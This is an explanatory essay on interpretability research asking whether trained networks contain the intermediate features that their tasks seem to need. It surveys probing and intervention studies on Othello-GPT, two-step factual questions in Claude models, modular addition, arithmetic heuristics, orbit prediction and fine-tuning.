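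Setting a unit to zero removes everything it responds to, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the network uses the unit than that it uses "snow". Bau and colleagues obtained more specific effects in an image-generating network trained on unlabeled photographs. In a version that generates outdoor scenes of churches, removing 20 units that matched trees erased more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network also generated the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added a door where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree.

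### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Board games let researchers look for more abstract concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed its network for a broad range of human chess concepts to find the layers and stages of training at which each became detectable. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes their conclusion that the network acquires human knowledge as it trains, but treats the general question as open.

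The probes show that the concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero, but not that it uses them to choose its moves. Some concepts are also easy to compute from the input position. Material balance, for example, is a weighted count of the pieces on each side, so a linear probe could calculate it directly from the input.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by never showing their network a board. They used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 grid. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours, which depend on the whole history of the game.

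Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "A4", and the network had to predict the next one. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02%.

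The board is an intermediate feature in the sense of $y = g(z(x))$: $x$ is the list of moves, $z(x)$ is the board they lead to, and $g$ gives the legal moves on that board. Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, their error rates were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

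Li et al. concluded from probes that Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict Othello moves, represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls such probe results suggestive but far from conclusive, because a powerful probe may itself compute the board from simpler features. The same kind of probe recovers little of the board from an untrained network, which partly answers this objection. But training might only have made those simpler features easier to read.

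Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for one square changed, repeated this through the later layers, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards from its training games.

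The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong feature. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%.

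A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. With black written as +1, the disc's colour is

$$c = s\,m$$

This is the parity of two bits, so no linear probe can compute it from $s$ and $m$, even if it can recover both perfectly. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 46% of the board averaged over a game. If it identified all of them and assigned disc colours at random, it would score about 73%, close to what the black-and-white probe achieved.

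The new directions also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the hidden state at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per case, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without intervention.

They also found an unexpected feature for the discs that the latest move had turned over. Subtracting its direction cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per case. It isn't clear what this feature is for, because although one could update a board by applying such changes move by move, a transformer with eight layers can't work through a game of up to 60 moves that way.

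*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. They suggest that the network may use a simpler rule once few squares are empty. Editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions, leaving 0.11 errors per case, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rule. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu likewise found that Othello-GPT uses the linear board only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

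### Testing the Othello result again

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, each model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text often slowed learning. With only 2,000 synthetic games, 74.4% of GPT-2's moves were illegal if it had been pretrained, compared with 49.2% if it started from random parameters. Mistral, however, did better with pretraining.

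Yuan and Søgaard then fitted a linear map from one model's final hidden states to another's and found them very similar. They regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models share a representation of the board, but it seems weaker in one respect. The models use their final hidden states to predict the next move, so two models that predict the same legal moves could have similar final states even if neither computed them from a board representation. An intervention would help determine whether they did.

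*MetaOthello* (2026) reports such a test for networks that learn several versions of the Othello rules. The experimenters added the probe directions for the board under one set of rules to the activations during games played under another. These directions changed the network's predictions about as well as directions fitted to the rules being played, even where the two sets were only moderately similar. So the network can use much of the same board representation for different versions of the game.

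A simpler question is how much of the board one can work out without computing any captures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gave a set of readers a summary of the moves that recorded who had placed each disc but not which discs had changed colour. They got 80% of the squares right. Garg measures how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

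Here the floor is 0.80, and the ceiling is 1 because the moves fully determine the board. A linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74, so its $U$ is $(0.74-0.80)/0.20 = -0.30$. Its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 0.99, with a floor of 0.81 and a $U$ of 0.92. Garg's non-linear probe had a $U$ of only 0.45, but the original non-linear probe, with an error of 1.7%, would have had a $U$ of about 0.92. The claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board therefore holds under the stricter test.

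### The middle step of two-step questions

Language models learn facts from text rather than from exact rules, so researchers have to choose questions whose middle step is already known. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle step is Stevie Wonder. They first checked whether this indirect description made his name easier to read from the hidden states of Llama 2 models. They then checked whether strengthening this signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother.

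For some kinds of question, there was evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

One possible reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it works out the singer in a late layer, the layers that could look up his mother may have already run. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late* by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the result. In up to 66% of the cases where a model had answered wrongly, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Because a single working pair counted as a success, this figure probably overstates how often timing alone caused the error. But it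 shows that a model can contain what it needs to answer a question and still get it wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues studied the Dallas question by replacing the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a trained substitute built from sparse features and tracing which features increased the activity of others. Features for "Texas" and for "capital" both strengthened the answer "Austin". They then changed the middle step. Swapping in features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", and features for Georgia changed it to "Atlanta". This evidence is detailed, but it covers one question in one model, which also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

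Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested many more questions on newer Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. To find these directions, they calculated how a small change in a hidden state affects the final hidden states at the same position and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

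$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \;\; (t' \ge t), \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are token positions, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final hidden state into scores for the next token, and "norm" is a rescaling step. A word scores highly if the hidden state tends to make the model produce that word, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging over contexts largely removes directions that lead to the word in only one context.

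For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states and left everything else alone. If $V$ holds the two directions and $c = V^{\dagger}h$ gives the amount of each, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the matching answer the most likely one in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

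The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already partly encoded the answer, "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the middle step or the answer. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer. Similarly, while Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

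With no intervention, Sonnet 4.5 answered the 50 questions almost perfectly without writing out the middle step. Failures on familiar two-step facts are therefore a much smaller problem for recent models than the 2024 experiments might suggest. But researchers chose these questions so that they would know the middle step, and the score is weak evidence of how often models can combine obscure facts.

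### Features that a model uses but does not put into words

The Jacobian lens finds directions that tend to produce words, so one might expect it to find only what a model is about to say. To test how much of a concept it captures, Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probes for the middle steps of 90 questions, using the average hidden state over several prompts that implied the same concept. They split each probe's direction into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction, measured as variance. Swapping the parts separately gave:

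| What the experimenters swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of each probe | 61% |
| The remainder of each probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

On these questions, nearly all the effect passed through the small part of the representation that is linked to words. The paper compares this part to a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a few of its contents available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether language models have subjective experiences.

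Other tasks used information that didn't pass through this part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though the language was decodable in both cases.

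A second experiment used text with lines of similar length. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have had some measure of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the experimenters asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. A model's description of its reasoning, or a readout based on words, can therefore miss features the model is using. Whether a feature shows up may depend on the task in the prompt.

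Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to produce next. Removing them over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on the two-step questions from almost perfect to almost zero, but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging sentiment. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

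The evidence has limits. The lens gives directions only for single-token concepts, and it shows little readable content in the first third of the layers. Swaps also often fail. When the experimenters replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, the matching answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps failed more often for concepts that were already faint in the lens, especially numbers. Either the model handles small numbers differently, or the lens has the wrong directions for them. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main experiments used models whose parameters are not public.

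### Concepts that researchers did not look for

Almost all these searches began with a concept the researchers expected to find. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit scores poorly if its concept is missing from their image collection, even if a person would clearly recognise that concept. In Othello-GPT, the first linear probes missed a linear representation of the board because the researchers had probed for black and white pieces. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might reasonably have concluded that the network didn't track the board.

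Researchers also have less reason to publish a search that finds nothing, so searches probably succeed less often than the published cases suggest. These cases show that training on final answers or on text can produce intermediate features, but they don't show what share of the expected features trained networks actually have.

Some published successes also look weaker with a better baseline. Besides Othello, Garg re-examined three well-known claims about language models:

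| Feature | How well the text alone predicts it | How well the published probes do |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City (Llama 2) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Truth of a translation, after training on statements comparing numbers | 49% | 97% |
| A user's age, gender, education or social status, in role-played conversations | 92–98% | 94–98% |

The first row gives the share of variation explained, and the other two give accuracy. The truth result is well supported, because wording cues learned from statements about numbers wouldn't help to classify translations. For places around the world, the probes also clearly outperformed predictions based on the spelling of the names. But the New York scores are no better than those achievable from borough names and numbers in the text. The probes for user attributes are hardly more accurate than a classifier that counts words, because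 the writers of those conversations deliberately included clues. The model may still represent these attributes internally, but testing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal them.

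## Does success at a task prove that the features are there?

For most tasks, nobody has probed a network for the intermediate features or changed them to see what happens. It's tempting to infer the features from good performance instead. If a model names state capitals as reliably as a geographer, surely it must work out which state each city is in. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds this reasoning throughout machine learning and breaks it into four steps:

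1. Networks now perform tasks that only people could perform before.
2. People rely on concepts for these tasks. They see a photograph as made up of objects, for example.
3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. Networks store these concepts in identifiable parts, such as single units.

Freiesleben accepts the first step because of the empirical results, although there are few theoretical guarantees. He rejects the fourth, but the argument doesn't need it, because a feature can be a direction that spans many units. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which follows from the first two only if there is no other way to do the task.

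### Other routes to the same answer

Freiesleben's example is a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use the shapes that define the two classes, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a fabric texture that people ignore, or an accident of the dataset, such as the background. All of these might give the same accuracy on photographs from the same collection.

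There is evidence that networks use features that people don't. A change to the pixels too small for a person to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben cites a 2019 study which concluded that such changes exploit patterns, often textures, that predict the class in natural photographs. He suspects that the predictive concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

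The argument's defenders have some good replies. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data, which would not work if all its features were accidents of the first dataset. A 2018 method finds a direction for a human concept in a classifier's activations and tests whether shifting the activations along it changes the predictions. It showed, for instance, that a network's recognition of fire engines depends on colour. And the panda example refutes only the claim that networks use human concepts and nothing else, since the network may well encode the animal's shape but give too much weight to its texture.

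Freiesleben concludes that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He says that part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept is present and changing the part changes how the concept affects the prediction. Measuring a network's accuracy does not test either condition.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition shows how different two perfect solutions can be. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, with number $t$ at

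$$E_t = (\cos wt,\ \sin wt), \qquad w = 2\pi k/59$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets the step between neighbours. What they did next varied. Some used a method that researchers already knew, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the two angles and reads off the number at the total. Others used a method they call the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle, and doubles its angle.

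An ordinary clock face, with 30° per hour, is enough to compare them:

| Sum (mod 12) | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint's angle, doubled | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300°, 90° | 390° = 30° | 15° → 30° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180°, 210° | 390° = 30° | 195° → 390° = 30° | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30°, 210° | 240° | no angle | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60°, 240° | 300° | no angle | 0 |

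When two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and the Pizza can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The scores that the two methods give to a candidate answer $c$ differ by exactly this weakness:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle, so Zhong and colleagues could tell the networks apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on $a-b$. In one network, after isolating a single circle, they found that the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With that circle alone, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with all six it got them all right. More circles help because numbers opposite on one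 circle needn't be opposite on another.

Which method a network learned depended on its architecture. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easy, whereas the Pizza only needs absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. As Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced a network's fixed attention with ordinary attention, training switched from producing the Pizza to producing the Clock. Many networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. Networks with other arrangements, such as a line, also reached perfect accuracy on sums outside the training set.

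Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms depends on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several partial descriptions of it. In both kinds of network, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together narrow it to one. The two methods also share an intermediate feature, since the Pizza's doubled angle is the angle that the Clock gets by adding. A perfect score is thus better evidence for an abstract feature like "the angle of the sum" than for any particular way of computing it, but it doesn't guarantee even that feature, as the networks without circles show.

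### Arithmetic without carrying

A language model that correctly works out 226 − 68 may not have a feature for borrowing, which a child working from right to left on paper has to do because 8 is larger than 6. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama 3 (in two sizes), Pythia and GPT-J solve such problems, and found neither the child's procedure nor a table of memorised sums. The models used a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers slightly more likely.

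One unit in Llama 3 8B, for example, is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores for numbers in that range. Other units respond to different conditions, such as an even first number or an input in a certain range. If some units raise the scores for results from 150 to 180 and others do so for results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and further rules can narrow these to one.

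Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the units that matter. About 200 units in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to get most problems right. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these units to a recognisable rule. They then switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and generally by less on others. No single rule was essential, because the model used several on each problem.

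The rules also help explain the errors. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable units on average than those it got right, but the units gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The researchers chose the categories of rule by hand, so they may have missed a more general pattern behind them. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes a digit-by-digit method awkward. Models that read one digit at a time might well learn to borrow.

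Someone who inferred from these models' arithmetic that they have a borrowing feature would have been wrong. The models do have intermediate features, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", but these differ from the borrowing step that people learn at school.

### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by gravity, which also accounts for much else, such as falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position.

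They then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. The correct law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

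where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of systems the program returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part, and each of five samples produced a different formula. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the test was possible to pass.

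Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test, the inductive-bias probe. (It isn't a probe in the usual sense, because it fine-tunes the whole network and looks only at its answers.) A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. Suppose one gives every American state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a model on the labels of a few cities. If the model sees that Dallas has the label 1 and relies on states, it should give Houston a 1 too. It shouldn't always give Oakland the same label as Dallas. One repeats this with many random labellings $D$. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label that the fine-tuned model gives to input $x$, and $z(x)$ is the intermediate feature, the two scores are

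$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid z(x)=z(x')\big)$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid z(x)\neq z(x')\big)$$

The first measures whether the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and the second whether it separates inputs with different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For orbits, where the state is continuous, they used a version that compares the network's predictions with those of a predictor given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. For Othello, a transformer trained on game records chose a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with random parameters, fine-tuned on the same labels, did no worse, at 0.71 and 0.84.

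A low score on Vafa and colleagues' test shows that a model doesn't favour the feature when it learns from about a hundred examples. The feature may still be there, so the Othello network may still have a board. The earlier experiments on Othello-GPT changed the board inside such a network, and its moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues also found that pretraining on games raised accuracy from 75% to 96% when they fine-tuned transformers on a larger dataset to say which colour had more discs.

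In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training text, so their failure to apply it here is weak evidence that they lack it.

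### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result to the original network's set-up. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and neighbouring tokens began training with unrelated random vectors. It therefore had to learn that position 3,000 is next to position 3,001, and it learned such relations only roughly. A linear probe of its token vectors explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. The network could hardly compute an inverse-square law without accurate positions.

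Liu and colleagues therefore gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions it could see:

| Positions visible | Force (variation explained by a linear probe) | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it seems to calculate a force. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position as

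$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the acceleration that the force produces. Two positions and the force are all one needs, whereas fitting an ellipse is easier with many points.

This is good evidence that the original failure wasn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that the second network uses Newton's law. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not change the force inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed. In their simplified world, the force is a fixed function of the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. A probe could therefore recover part of the force from a network that had learned no physics, which may be why even the network that fits ellipses scores 90%.

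The network that was given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve averages out noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on the original task would have picked the one that represents force less well.

### When varied goals require a model

Success is much stronger evidence that a system has a model of the world if the system can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can reconstruct how an environment behaves from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

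The environment has a finite number of states, and each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability $p$. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $n$ is greater than 1, one can then estimate each of these transition probabilities from the agent's choices, and the estimate differs from $p$ by at most

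$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001.

The proof has the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and that the agent will press it ten times. For each number $k$, we let the agent choose whether to aim for at most $k$ openings or for more than $k$. A perfect agent picks "more than $k$" up to $k=6$ and "at most $k$" from $k=7$, so we can infer from where it switches that the probability is close to 0.7. The agent never states this probability, but it could not choose well without being sensitive to it.

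Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices place no useful limit on the probabilities if the agent is only good at goals that its next action settles. Even a far-sighted agent need not have learned about rare events. But the proof only needs the agent to do well on a small selection of goals, and in their experiments the method recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of meeting its assumptions. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), makes the same claim for agents that can't see the whole state.

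The theorem is about what one can infer from an agent's behaviour, not which features one can read inside it. Imagine an agent that consists of an enormous table listing the best action for every state and goal. One could question it about the door and arrive at 0.7, but the questioner would be doing the calculation, since the table contains no probabilities and the agent takes no intermediate steps. Mutual information has the same problem, because a network's states can contain everything about a feature in a form that nothing in the network reads. A real network is far too small to hold such a table, so it probably does compute something like the probabilities, but that argument is separate from the theorem.

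The theorem doesn't conflict with the orbit experiment either, because the two use different definitions of "world model". Richens and colleagues count anything that predicts the next state, and by that standard the orbit network has an excellent world model. Vafa and colleagues were looking for the quantities from which Newton's theory derives its predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that one can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model.

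### Same output, different internals

A network may also have the right information but organise it badly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) criticises the belief that representations improve as networks grow and perform better. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network holds what should be one piece of information in several disconnected places, and entangled if functions that should be independent affect one another.

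A network with a fractured "Texas" might use one Texas feature for questions about capitals and another for questions about borders. It would answer both kinds correctly, but correcting the first feature would leave the second unchanged. If "Texas" were also entangled with, say, cattle farming, the correction might change answers about beef.

The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so we can also display what each hidden unit computes as a picture. Kumar and colleagues compared networks evolved through an open-ended search with networks they trained by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the hidden units were very different. The evolved networks had largely separate, reusable parts, while the trained ones were fractured and entangled.

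These networks are tiny, and training a network to copy one picture does not favor reusing anything. Pretraining on text favors features that help with many predictions, so the result may not carry over to language models. But some findings in language models do resemble fracture. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" by Gurnee and colleagues changed which author the model named but not the language it wrote in, which suggests that the model represents the language of a passage in more than one place. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that ordinary tests miss this because two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

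### How many solutions a test leaves

Success counts as evidence for a feature to the extent that a model without the feature would have failed. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{no feature}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{feature})}{P(\text{no feature})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{feature})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{no feature})}$$

A model that has memorised a link from Dallas to Austin can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas as easily as a model that works out "Texas". The last fraction is then close to 1, so a pass hardly changes the odds. A stronger test is to invent a law, tell the model that Texas has passed it, and ask whether it applies in El Paso, because a memorised link from El Paso to Austin doesn't help. If models with the feature pass this test 90% of the time and models without it 10%, a pass multiplies the odds by nine.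 A second test like this multiplies them by nine again only if shortcuts that might work on the first would not also work on the second.

When a model passes more varied tests, fewer solutions that lack the feature remain possible. This is why the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires success at a range of goals, and why orbit predictions, however accurate, could not show whether a model had learned Kepler's laws or Newton's.

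Many tests of the same kind can overlook a missing feature that a different test could reveal. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned Othello and fine-tuned them to write out the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but those with mistakes frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Their transformer also separated two boards less well when both allowed the same moves (0.46) than when the moves differed (0.63). A network that tracks only enough of the board to find the legal moves could pass a million tests of legal play, but asking it who owns a particular disc could immediately show that it doesn't track the whole board.

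## Does fine-tuning build new features or reuse those of the base model?

When a fine-tuned model has an intermediate feature, the base model may have had it already. Many researchers expect this to be the usual case. On this reuse view, pretraining creates the concepts, and fine-tuning changes which of them influence the answer. The main reason, given by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, is that fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, so its changes should be limited. The training signal can also carry much less information than in pretraining, where the model is given the correct token at every position. A grader who marks a whole answer right or wrong provides at most one bit.

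Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model to add sales tax to orders. The base model already encodes "Texas" when it reads "Dallas". Fine-tuning might reuse that feature by connecting it to the tax calculation, or by making it active on order forms where it used to be inactive. The model might also have to learn in which states the shop has a warehouse. If no simple probe can find this information in the base model's hidden states but one can in the fine-tuned model's, fine-tuning has built a new feature. The totals are correct in all these cases, so telling reuse from a new feature requires comparing the internals of the two models.

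The early evidence favoured reuse. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from one image network into another that had to recognise different objects. The first layers worked as well for the new task as for the old one, and networks that started with copied layers and trained further did better than those that started from random weights. Merchant and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning changed mainly the upper layers of BERT, and Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that it strengthened a mechanism for tracking objects that the starting model already had. In *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task* (2024), Lin fine-tuned GPT-2 on a decision-making task adapted from neuroscience. The fine-tuned model depended heavily on its pretrained representations, while a copy trained from scratch developed mechanisms more specific to the task.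 Even so, Minder and colleagues called conclusive evidence for reuse elusive.

### Wrappers around an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small transformers whose abilities they could control. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model on several tasks with strings of letters, including counting how often "a" occurs, and then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data they planted a shortcut, by making every string contain exactly one more "b" than "a". A model can then get every answer right without counting "b" at all:

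$$\hat n_b = n_a + 1$$

Given a string with four a's and two b's, such a model answers 5. Jain and colleagues call the added step, here "+1", a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, and $f$ stays intact inside the model.

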